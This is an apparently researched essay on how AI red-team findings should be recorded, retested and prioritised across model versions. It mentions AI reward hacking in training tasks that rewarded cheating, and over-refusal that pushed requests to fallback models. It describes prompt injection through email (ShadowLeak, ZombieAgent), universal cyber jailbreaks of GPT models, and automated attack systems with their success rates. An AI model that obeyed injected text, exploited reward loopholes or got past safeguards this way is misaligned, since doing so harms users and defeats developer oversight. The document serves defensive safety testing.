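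Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in making their flaws sound serious, and the press coverage relies heavily on its account. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* gives the same months for the report and the fix. Radware's timeline also records that BugCrowd, the service it used to report the flaw, reproduced the attack. The Hacker News describes ZombieAgent as a variant of ShadowLeak, which seems right because in both attacks the system treated text in somebody else's email as an instruction. The first fix left that weakness in place.

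Ordinary software has the same problem. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of security flaws that needed more than one patch, describes a case from a Linux file system. The first patch added a check on the size of a number, but the check was faulty, and the complete repair came 18 days later. The study also notes that earlier research often assumed code was safe after a patch. A testing team makes the same assumption if it marks a finding as closed as soon as the developer ships a fix.

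### The fix never reached the next model

A new model may lack a fix made to the old one because its developer trained it from an earlier starting point, or began the work before testers found the flaw. Someone then has to carry the fix over, by adding the extra training examples to the new model's training data or copying a line into its system prompt. A new team may later delete that line because nobody remembers what it was for. OpenSSH lost its fix in a similar way, when a revision of its logging code accidentally removed it.

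Clear public cases are hard to find, because an outsider would need to know both that the old fix had worked and that the new model lacked it. *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, describes flaws in ChatGPT that it calls persistent and that were present with GPT-5. At least one attack has also carried over between DeepSeek models. These cases suggest that a weakness can outlast a change of model, but they don't show that a confirmed fix was lost.

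There is better evidence that a fix can carry over to the next model but work less well there. Anthropic's browser safeguards protected Mythos 5 much less well than they protected Opus 4.8. A team that tested the safeguards only on Opus 4.8 before carrying them over would have overestimated how well they protected Mythos 5.

### Why nobody notices

Many of these losses would show up at once if somebody ran the right test. One reason they escape notice is that developers tend to summarise a round of testing in a single rate, and a rate can improve while individual tests get worse. A negative flip is a test that the old version passed and the new version fails. Suppose that a developer runs 1,000 tests on two versions of a model, and the number of failures falls from 50 to 40:

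| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passed** | 925 | 25 | 950 |
| **Old version failed** | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| **Total** | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The failure rate has dropped from 5% to 4%, which looks like good news. But 25 tests that used to pass now fail, and they make up most of the 40 remaining failures. The improvement comes from the 35 tests that the update repaired:

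new failures = old failures + negative flips − repairs = 50 + 25 − 35 = 40.

The totals show only the difference between repairs and negative flips. A fall from 50 failures to 40 could mean 10 repairs and no negative flips, or 50 repairs and 40 negative flips. The developer can distinguish these cases only by comparing the two versions test by test. The totals also count every test equally, so 35 repairs to mildly rude replies would outweigh 25 new failures on requests for help with fraud. Some of the 25 may be due to chance, since a model's replies vary from run to run, but the developer can't check that without knowing which tests they are.

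Flips on this scale are realistic. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models, with the randomness in their replies switched off. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, depending on the model, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The study measured correct answers, so it doesn't show how often safety tests flip, but it suggests that flips are hard to predict. The flipped problems weren't simply those on which the old model had been least confident, and no single warning sign worked across all the updates and tasks.

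Safety results can hide losses in the same way. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that in one automated jailbreak test, the attacker succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.6% against Fable 5. But in longer conversations about biological weapons, the share of safe responses fell from 94% to 73% for customers who reach the model through their own software. In Anthropic's chat app, it fell only from 92% to 89%. Anyone who looked only at the jailbreak test, or only at the app's results on biological weapons, would have concluded that very little had changed.

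Comparing too few versions also hides losses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the gap between how well models' code works and how secure it is. For three Chinese developers, the gap widened in the middle versions and then narrowed, so comparing just the first and newest versions would have shown only progress. The researchers saw the widening when they took 50 code samples per task, but not when they took one.

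Another reason is that people rarely recheck something they have marked as closed. While working on Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that about half of the simulated computer tasks it used in training rewarded cheating or left an opportunity for it. It had checked those tasks before, and they hadn't changed since, but the older models it used for the check couldn't find the loopholes, and it hadn't repeated the check when more capable models arrived. Similarly, a recorded attack that failed because an old model was too weak to follow it may work on a stronger successor, even if every guardrail stays the same.

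Outside testers may not know that there is anything to retest. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that, after users complained, Anthropic said in June 2026 it would start telling them when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Downgrades have also caused problems for professional testers. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the team behind a test of long tasks found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The system switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and noted the switch in a separate log, where someone reading only the responses would miss it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, included the fallback answers in its scores, while another tester, Vals AI, published scores both with and without them. In a safety test, the same confusion could lead a team to credit Fable 5 with a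 refusal that came from Opus 4.8.

Even a team that replays every closed finding on the correct model can fail to notice that a fix was too narrow. If someone had replayed ShadowLeak every day in the autumn of 2025, the attack would presumably have failed every time, and the fix would have appeared to work during the 81 days that OpenAI took to close ZombieAgent.

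## What should be recorded about each finding?

Marking ShadowLeak as "closed" in September 2025 would have been accurate only for the attack Radware had reported, because the weakness behind it remained. To avoid that mistake, testers have to record what they tried after the fix, on which system, and how many times. The record should be complete enough for a tester who never met the original finders to repeat their work a year later and compare the results.

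Here is how a record might look for the invented case in which a fictional framing got an assistant to help with fraud:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack | Full text of the conversation, with a script that replays it |
| General technique | Fictional framing |
| Harm | Usable help with defrauding a named type of victim |
| Version and configuration | Version 1, chat app, standard system prompt, output classifier on, lowest reasoning setting |
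| Attempts and successes | 40 of 100, where an attempt is one message in a new conversation |
| Judge | Name and version of the judge model, its instructions, and all 100 responses |
| Severity | Moderate, with the date and the scale used |
| Layer of the fix | Safety training, added in version 2 |
| Evidence for the fix | Replay on version 2: 0 of 100; no variants tried |
| Later retests | Version 3: not run. Version 4: 15 of 100 |

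The "not run" entry for version 3 is worth keeping because a blank might later be mistaken for a clean result. Since nobody tested that version, the team can't tell which of two updates undid the fix.

### What each field is for

Each finding should have separate entries for the attack and the technique. To replay an attack, a tester needs the exact text, including earlier turns of the conversation and any web page or email the system read. To write a variant, the tester needs to know what the attack exploited. Adaptive attacks have no fixed text, so the record should also include the attacking model, its instructions and the number of tries it had. Anyone repeating Franco's persuasion test would need the attacker as well as its old prompts. A collection of working attacks is dangerous if it leaks, so access should be limited. For example, the safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System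 Card* (2026) summarizes a fuller internal report for the public and leaves out details that could help attackers.

A description of the harm stays useful longer than a category label. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests into one and renamed "violence" to "gore". The second change affected only the name, but a tester searching for old results under "violence" could easily think the test had disappeared.

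Recording the judge and the responses helps testers catch false alarms. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of acceptable responses on the hate test fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5, which looked like a regression. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. A team can make this check only if it has kept the responses. It can also give the saved responses to a new judge, which is the simplest way to find out whether a changed score reflects the model or the grading. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

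The version field should identify the model's snapshot and settings as well as its name. When OpenAI compares a new model with an old one, it uses a recent snapshot of the old one, whose scores may differ from those at launch. According to *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because most use happens there, and its capability tests at the highest. An attack that works at one setting may fail at another, so a replay at the wrong setting could make a fix look better or worse than it is. For the same reason, the record should list the system prompt, the classifiers and their thresholds, the tools, and whether testers used the app or reached the model through their own software. If the system can hand a request to another model, the record should also identify which model answered.

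From the layer field, a team can see which changes put a fix at risk. Before the launch of GPT-5.5, persistent expert testers could get the model itself to give forbidden help with biology, but a classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. Recording those findings as "blocked" would be accurate but less useful than "the model fails and the classifier blocks it", from which whoever next retrains the classifier can see that the fix depends on it.

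A fix may also protect only some of the models in a family. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol and Terra have a new kind of classifier that monitors the model's internal activations and can pause a response while a second check determines whether it is harmful. Luna, the cheapest version, doesn't have one. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. A fix to these classifiers therefore doesn't protect Luna, and it has to be rebuilt for the next model. One finding may need a separate status for each model it affects.

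Fixes can also move between layers. Earlier OpenAI models relied partly on cautious prompting to stop them from overwriting users' data during coding work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the behaviour into the model and dropped the extra prompting. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, though the two were equal on a measure that also required finishing the task. If the record still listed the prompt as the fix, a tester might add it back before a retest and test a setup that is no longer in use.

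Testers should add each retest to the record without overwriting earlier ones, and keep the raw logs. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, takes this approach in its draft jailbreak benchmark, which provides datasets, configurations and run logs as evidence for auditors.

### From open to retired

Seven statuses cover most of what can happen to a finding:

| Status | Evidence that puts a finding there |
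|---|---|
| Open | Testers have reproduced the attack, and no fix is in place |
| Fix deployed but untested | The developer has shipped a change, and nobody has reported a retest |
| Confirmed on replay | The recorded attack, run unchanged on the system users get, stays below a success rate set in advance |
| Confirmed on variants | A stated set of variants stays below that rate too |
| Resurfaced | The attack works again after an earlier confirmation |
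| Risk accepted | A named person has decided not to fix it, and has given reasons and a date for review |
| Retired | The test no longer applies, for example because the feature is gone or the policy now allows the request |

A finding counts as "open" only after someone reproduces it, because some reports are mistaken or depend on a lucky run. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a government process that would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test the attack on other companies' models, and then rate its severity.

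Two of the statuses are easy to misuse. If the attack works after an untested fix, the finding goes back to "open", not "resurfaced". If a variant succeeds where the original attack still fails, the old finding can stay at "confirmed on replay", and the variant gets its own record linked to the old one. For example, ZombieAgent would have been an open finding linked to ShadowLeak.

"Confirmed on variants" is the strongest status and also the vaguest, since nobody can try every variant. Five rewordings by the person who wrote the fix are weaker evidence than a week of testing by outside experts who know how the fix works. The record should include who wrote the variants, how many they wrote and what they knew about the safeguards. It should also include the version tested, because a confirmation on one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

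Accepting a risk can be reasonable. Anthropic lists some cybersecurity work as low-risk, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Its classifiers for Fable 5 block much of this work as a precaution, but the company doesn't expect them to catch all of it. A jailbreak that gets only this kind of help may not justify a fix that would inconvenience thousands of programmers. But a decision to accept a risk because the model isn't good enough at the task to matter needs another look when a better model arrives.

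Many teams would file a confirmed fix, an untested fix, an accepted risk and an obsolete test all under "closed". The untested fix needs a replay now, the confirmed fix needs one after the next relevant change, the accepted risk needs somebody to reconsider it, and the obsolete test needs no further work. A team that records only "closed" has to reconstruct each finding's history to tell which kind it is.

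### Claimed fixes and tested fixes

Three episodes from 2026 show how much the evidence behind a fix can vary, even among well-resourced developers and testers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Two weeks later, CNAS noted that the severity of the finding was still in dispute. Anthropic had called it a potential narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence", while the administration had emphasised that a highly credible partner had reported it. A written record with transcripts and success counts might not have settled the dispute, but it would have given both sides the same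 facts to discuss.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good replay result, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether it tried variants. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Outside testing matters a lot, but we have only Anthropic's summary of the results, which concerns the safeguards as a whole. On this evidence, the finding should be recorded as "confirmed on replay". CAISI's work might justify a higher status if the details were public.

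The remaining 1% or less also needs interpreting. If an attack works once in a hundred tries and each try is independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker, in which case repeating the attack would gain little. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. A tester replaying the attack should therefore judge the answer the user finally receives and also note whether the classifier fired. The record should also state that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which gives Anthropic a reason to loosen it later.

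The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a single attack that works on many different forbidden requests. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the attack the same way, based on the institute's own account. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

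To its credit, OpenAI disclosed this in its system card. The card also says that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks that other outside testers found in separate campaigns. Those findings should be recorded as "confirmed on replay", but on the published evidence AISI's should be recorded as "fix deployed but untested". A single line saying that OpenAI had addressed the jailbreaks found before launch would have hidden this difference, and AISI's is the more worrying case.

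In July, OpenAI reported that AISI had tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and that OpenAI had improved the safeguards in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

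Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI could read the monitoring model's reasoning, see the exact wording of the policy and find out immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, so a criminal would take longer to succeed. AISI's speed is still strong evidence that fixing individual attacks had not removed the weakness they shared. OpenAI says it retests jailbreaks after mitigating them, but its account of AISI's work includes no retest results. The fixes may well deserve "confirmed on replay", but they should not be rated "confirmed on variants", because AISI expects more attacks of the same kind.

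The same card has a fuller record for an attack that OpenAI found itself, in an automated search that used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The company measured success as the share of tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, that an attacker could complete by getting past all the safeguards. The best universal jailbreak reached 10.0% at first and 0% after further fixes. With blocking switched off, it reached 83.0%, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. The attack had hardly reduced the model's abilities, and blocking provided most of the protection against it. A tester reading this entry later would know that the attack could work again if somebody adjusted the blocking.

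### Scoring severity, and scoring it again

A record also needs a severity score, partly because teams use it to decide what to retest first. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
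| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

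The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a practical problem. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open finding, or if it has already produced something dangerous, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software.

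Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the last. It gives no exact multiplier, but if the multiplier were four, one CJS-4 finding would be as serious as 64 findings at CJS-1. Averaging the levels across a list of findings would therefore be misleading.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the level drops to CJS-0 because an attacker could find the same flaw with any scanner, so the capability gain is zero.

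A finding's score can also rise. A secret technique becomes much easier to obtain once somebody posts it online, and an old jailbreak may unlock more dangerous help when it works on a more capable model. Companies may also be slow to learn how many people know a technique. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. So a team should score a finding again when the model changes, when the technique becomes public or when rival tools catch up. It should keep the old scores with their dates, since a drop from CJS-3 to CJS-0 might otherwise look like the result of a fix.

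Measuring harm against existing tools is sensible, but it also suits developers. Anthropic found in its tests that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5 had for Amazon's researchers. If that is right, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the principle has wider support. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as Anthropic, released a similar framework in November 2026. It also has a baseline that moves as other tools improve, and it scores four similar axes from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean harmless. It is taking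 comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Because the scales are still changing, a record should name the scale and its version and keep the score on each axis, so that the result can be converted later. CNAS suggests another axis, which is worth recording whichever scale a team uses: whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. Testers can measure this directly, but to score capability gain they have to judge what attackers could do without the model.

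Anthropic's scale and the Forum's are both for cybersecurity, so neither would help much with the fraud example or with harmful advice to somebody in distress. A team has to write its own definitions for such findings. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft advises judging a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. By that standard, the fraud finding would become more severe once the developer let the assistant send email, even if the attack succeeded no more often than before.

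## How does the record decide what to test first?

The order of retests depends on each finding's history as well as its severity. A moderate finding that keeps coming back may be more urgent than a critical one whose fix has held through ten updates. Software engineers have faced similar choices for decades and often use a test's past results to decide when to run it again.

### Ordering software tests by their history

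Many software teams can't run every test after every change, for instance because testing has to finish overnight. Earlier methods for choosing among tests looked only at the latest change and ignored previous rounds of testing. Kim and Porter (2002), in *A History-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Regression Testing in Resource Constrained Environments*, proposed giving each test a score and updating it after every round:

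new score = α × latest result + (1 − α) × old score

The latest result is 1 or 0, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the latest round counts. Suppose 1 means the test failed, α is 0.5, and each test's first result is its starting score. A test that failed and then passed twice scores 0.25, while one that passed twice and then failed scores 0.5, so the team would run the second test first.

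The result can also record whether the team ran the test at all. If 1 means the team skipped it and α is close to 0, tests that nobody has run lately rise to the top, and the team works through the whole suite over several rounds. Kim and Porter tried this rotation on eight C programs, the largest of about 6,200 lines. In one experiment they added a new fault each round and ran only 5% of the tests. Rotation took an average of 7.4 rounds to find a fault, compared with 8.7 for choosing tests at random. Choosing at random among the tests that touched the changed code was faster, at 6.5 rounds. But both random methods sometimes hadn't found a fault when the experiment stopped after 50 rounds, while rotation found every fault. For safety testing, that reliability may matter more than finding faults slightly sooner on average.

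Kim and Porter described the failure-based score but didn't test it, so the evidence for ordering by past failures comes from later work. Most of that work uses a measure called APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, which is higher when an order reveals faults earlier. For n tests and m faults, where Tᵢ is the position of the first test that reveals fault i,

APFD = 1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n).

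Suppose a suite has ten tests, and two of them each reveal a different fault. If those two run first and fourth, APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. If they run seventh and tenth, it is 1 − 17/20 + 1/20 = 0.20. Random orders average 0.5.

*Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) compared several test orders on three large projects, each with thousands of tests: BMW's self-driving software, the code-quality tool Teamscale, and the software developer platform GitLab.

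| What the order is based on | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random order) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Which tests failed recently | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Similarity between the test and the changed code | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| A model trained on which tests developers edited along with which code | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| A model trained on past failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

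Running recently failed tests first did far better than a random order, which is encouraging for a team that has a record of failures but no machine learning. The models trained on past failures did better still. But 39% of the tests that failed had no earlier failure on record, and a rule based only on past failures can't pick those out.

### Learned selection at Facebook and Google

Large companies already use trained models to decide which tests to run. *Predictive test selection* describes Facebook's system, which was trained on past code changes and test results. The paper reports that after more than a year in use, the system caught over 99.9% of regressions before other engineers could see them, while running a third of the tests that depended on the changed code. Facebook says this doubled the efficiency of its testing infrastructure.

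Google periodically runs all the tests that recent changes could have affected, but a broken test can take an hour or two to show up this way. In *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025) added smaller rounds of testing about every 20 minutes. A model ranks the tests by how likely they are to be newly broken, using facts such as how often each has failed and how closely it depends on the changed files. On three months of Google's records, running the top-ranked quarter of tests found 85% of the breaking changes, compared with 56% for a random quarter. The median time to detect a breakage fell from 107 minutes to 37.

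Running a random quarter of the test suite finds more than a quarter of the breaking changes, because one change often breaks several tests and any of them can reveal it. If a change breaks three tests, a random quarter of the suite has about a 58% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.75³).

### Which assumptions fail for language models

A safety team can't simply copy these systems, partly because it has much less data. Google's evaluation included about 20,000 breaking changes. BMW's software had the fewest failures of Jungwirth and colleagues' three projects, but it still had 613 confirmed failures in 90 days. A safety team with 200 confirmed fixes and one update a week might see failures resurface only a few times a year, far too few to train a model on. Waiting for more data may not help much, because old data can go stale. Google's model worked best when Kondareddy and colleagues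 trained it on three weeks of results, and did worse with either more or less.

Facebook and Google also start by discarding every test that doesn't depend on the changed code, but a safety team can't rule out any finding this way after a change to a model's weights.

Noisy results are also a problem. Jungwirth and colleagues had failures confirmed by reruns, so they trained their models mostly on real ones. When they reversed 10% of the training labels, the models trained on past failures got significantly worse on all three projects. A language model's replies vary from run to run, so a safety team can only estimate whether a finding has resurfaced, and some labels in its record will be wrong.

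Missing a failing test is also less serious at Google than it would be for a safety team. If a bad change breaks ten tests, engineers need to find only one of them to trace the change and reverse it, which fixes the other nine. If they find none, the next full round will probably reveal the problem about an hour later. A safety team that finds that an old fraud attack works again learns little about whether the self-harm fix still holds, and it may not be able to reverse months of training. If the team has no full round planned before release, users may be the first to find the failures it missed.

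Finally, APFD counts every fault equally and ignores the resources each test uses. Elbaum, Malishevsky and colleagues (2001) proposed accounting for both fault severity and test cost in *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*. *Historical Value-Based Approach for Cost-cognizant Test Case Prioritization to Improve the Effectiveness* combines these with test history, and argues that methods which treat all tests and faults alike often produce unsuitable orders in practice. Tests and faults probably vary even more in AI safety, where one test may check for a rude reply and another may run an agent for an hour to see whether it will help to attack a power station.

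### A score for each finding

With so little data, a safety team is better off with a simple score that it can check by hand:

priority = chance of resurfacing × severity ÷ cost

The chance is the probability that the latest change has brought the finding back. Severity is a weight, and cost covers the runs, the judging and any staff time. Multiplying chance by severity gives the risk that the test would check, and dividing that by cost gives the risk checked per unit of cost. The example below uses severity weights of 1, 4, 16 and 64 for low, medium, high and critical findings, because each level should be several times more serious than the last.

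The chance is the hardest part to estimate. The obvious method is to divide the number of times the finding has resurfaced, r, by the number of past changes after which the team retested it, n. But after a single clean retest, this would give a chance of zero, and the finding would drop to the bottom of the list. A brand-new fix would have no estimate at all. A better formula is

chance = (r + 1) / (n + 5).

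This amounts to giving every finding an imaginary history of five changes and one resurfacing. A new fix therefore starts at 1/5, or 20%. The estimate falls to 10% after five clean retests and to 2% after 45, so the imaginary history matters less as real results accumulate.

In statistical terms, the imaginary history is a prior, which describes what the team believes before it sees any data. The prior here is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4, so its average is 1/5. Each resurfacing adds one to the first parameter and each clean retest adds one to the second, so the average after r resurfacings in n retests is (r + 1)/(n + 5).

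The 20% is an assumption, and a team should replace it once it has enough of its own records. If its fixed problems have come back after 4% of changes, it could use (r + 0.2)/(n + 5), which starts every finding at 4% and gives the prior the same weight as before. n should count only changes after which someone ran the test, because a skipped test is no evidence that the fix held.

Three invented findings illustrate the score. Finding A is critical and has never come back. Finding B is medium severity and has come back twice. Finding C is high severity and was fixed recently.

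| Finding | Weight | Resurfaced | Chance | Risk | Cost | Risk per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 0 of 5 | 1/10 | 6.4 | 40 | 0.16 |
| B | 4 | 2 of 5 | 3/10 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.60 |
| C | 16 | New fix | 1/5 | 3.2 | 4 | 0.80 |

C is tested first, then B, then A. A carries more risk than B and C combined, but it ranks last because it takes so many resources to test.

### Why the most severe findings need a guaranteed place

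Suppose the team has a budget of 44. If it follows the ranking, it runs C and B for a total cost of 6. The remaining 38 isn't enough for A, so the team checks only 3.2 + 1.2 = 4.4 units of risk. Running A and C instead would cost exactly 44 and check 6.4 + 3.2 = 9.6 units, more than twice as much.

Ranking by risk per unit of cost works well when each test is small compared with the budget, but it can fail badly when one test would use up most of the money. Choosing the best set of tests within a budget is a version of the knapsack problem. A computer can search for the best combination, which here is A and C.

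The exact ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. B would rank above C if each severity level were only twice as serious as the last, or if new fixes started at 4% instead of 20%. In both cases, testing A and C would still check more risk than testing B and C (1.6 units against 1.4 in the first case, and about 1.9 against 1.5 in the second).

Even the best combination can leave out a critical finding. If the team had ten findings like C, it could test all of them for 40 and check 32 units of risk, five times as much as by testing A. The score for A also falls with every clean retest. After 59 of them, its chance would be 1/64 and its risk just 1 unit, below the 1.2 for B. A team that relied only on the scores would therefore eventually stop testing its most dangerous finding.

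The case for testing A anyway is that the scores are least trustworthy for findings like it. Nobody knows whether a critical failure is 64 or 1,000 times as bad as a low one. The chance of a regression is also uncertain, since a long run of clean results on old versions may mean little if the next version is very different. Wrongly skipping A could lead to a disaster, whereas the team could probably repair the damage from wrongly skipping B.

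The team should therefore reserve budget for the most severe findings before it ranks the rest. In the example, A would take 40 of the 44 units, and the remaining 4 would go to C. The list of reserved findings has to stay short, or it will use up the whole budget. When a full test would use too much of the budget to run after every small change, the team can sometimes run a smaller one. If a classifier stops the attack, for instance, the team can send the recorded attack through the classifier alone each week and save the full test for a new model or a major release.

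### Which layer changed, and which layer holds the fix

The formula treats all past changes alike, but a fix in a classifier is much more likely to break when someone retrains the classifier than when someone edits the system prompt. If the record lists what changed each time, the team can count each kind of change separately.

Suppose two of the five past changes for B retrained the model and three adjusted a classifier. B came back after both retrainings but never after a classifier change. If the next change is another retraining, the estimate is (2 + 1)/(2 + 5), or about 43%. If it is another classifier change, the estimate is (0 + 1)/(3 + 5), or about 13%. B's risk is then about 1.7 units in the first case and 0.5 in the second, compared with 1.2 when the team ignored the kind of change. Both estimates rest on very few results, so the prior strongly affects them.

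For a new fix, the team has no such history and has to reason from how the guardrails work:

| What changed | Fix in safety training | Fix in a classifier | Fix in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Raise a lot | Raise | Raise |
| Classifier or its threshold | Little change | Raise a lot | Little change |
| System prompt | Raise slightly | Little change | Raise a lot |

A change to the weights raises the estimate in every column because the other layers depend on the model too. The new model may follow the system prompt less closely, or phrase harmful answers in ways the classifier doesn't recognise. Anthropic's browser safeguards, for example, protected Mythos 5 much less well than Opus 4.8. The "little change" entries hold only if testers recorded the right layer. If they credited safety training with a refusal that came from a classifier, they would lower the estimate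 when they should raise it. New tools are harder to put in a table because they can change the severity of old findings as well as their chance of returning.

The team can put numbers on such judgements by multiplying the odds. For C, a chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If C's fix is in a classifier that someone has just retrained, the team might multiply the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50%. C's risk would then rise from 3.2 units to 8. If the change was to something unrelated, the team might divide the odds by four, which lowers the chance to about 6% and the risk to 0.9 units. The factor of four is a guess, and the team should adjust it as results come in. Multiplying the odds rather than the chance itself ensures that the chance never goes above 100%.

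Jungwirth and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of information can make up for a short history. One of their models was trained only on which tests developers had edited along with which code, without any data on past failures, yet it scored between 0.86 and 0.91. It was also less affected by wrong labels than the model trained on failures. But links between tests and code are far more precise than links between findings and layers. If the record shows only that 150 fixes are in the safety training, the team knows that a retraining could have broken any of them, but not which few are most likely to have broken.

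### Confirmed fixes, untested fixes and open findings

A fix that testers have already confirmed is a strong candidate for retesting after a relevant change, because only a problem that was confirmed fixed can resurface. The team knows what the result should be, so if an attack that succeeded in none of 100 attempts now succeeds in 15, something has probably changed. The developer may also be relying on the fix, for instance by offering the model to schools because of it.

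The estimate should take into account how strongly the fix was confirmed. A fix that has withstood a week of variants from outside experts is probably less fragile than one that has passed a single replay, so the team could start its estimate below 20%.

An untested fix, such as the one for the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, needs its first test right away, even if nothing else has changed. If it passes, the team can rank it as a new fix.

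The chance of resurfacing does not apply to an open finding, because the attack already works and there is no fix to lose. Replaying the attack still shows whether the new version has made the problem better or worse, which is especially useful if a developer hopes that general improvements in safety training will solve it without a specific fix. A rise in the attack's success rate from 40% to 90% would also be a regression, but a small number of runs will usually reveal a change that large, and the team should budget for them separately.

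If the team instead ranked all its findings by how likely the attack was to work, the open findings would fill the top of the list, and the team would spend most of its budget confirming what it already knew. Software testers face the same problem. Jungwirth and colleagues warn that models using past failure rates tend to favour tests that fail repeatedly, which can make the models look better than they are. Kondareddy and colleagues avoided this by training Google's model to predict which tests would newly break.

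### Keeping part of the budget for new attacks

Before ranking old findings, a team should also set aside part of its budget for new attacks. The record can help the team choose these too, because it shows which general techniques have worked well against the system. Two automated attack systems show how much this kind of memory can help, and why a team shouldn't rely on it for every decision.

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that chooses from a library of attack methods. It records how often each method and combination of methods has worked and what it cost. For each new harmful request it tests, the system looks up similar past cases, and a language model uses them to choose the next attack. The table shows the results against GPT-4o on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

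| How the system chose attacks | Attack success rate | Queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with memory | 69% | 16 |
| Language model without memory | 43% | 24 |
| At random | 12% | 20 |

Memory raised the success rate by 26 percentage points and reduced the number of queries by a third. The language model's own judgement about which attack suited which request had a slightly larger effect, raising the success rate by 31 points even without memory. Zhou and colleagues also tested the value of new attacks. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the system succeeded 75% of the time with only human-designed attacks, and 82% after it added attacks it had developed from recent research papers.

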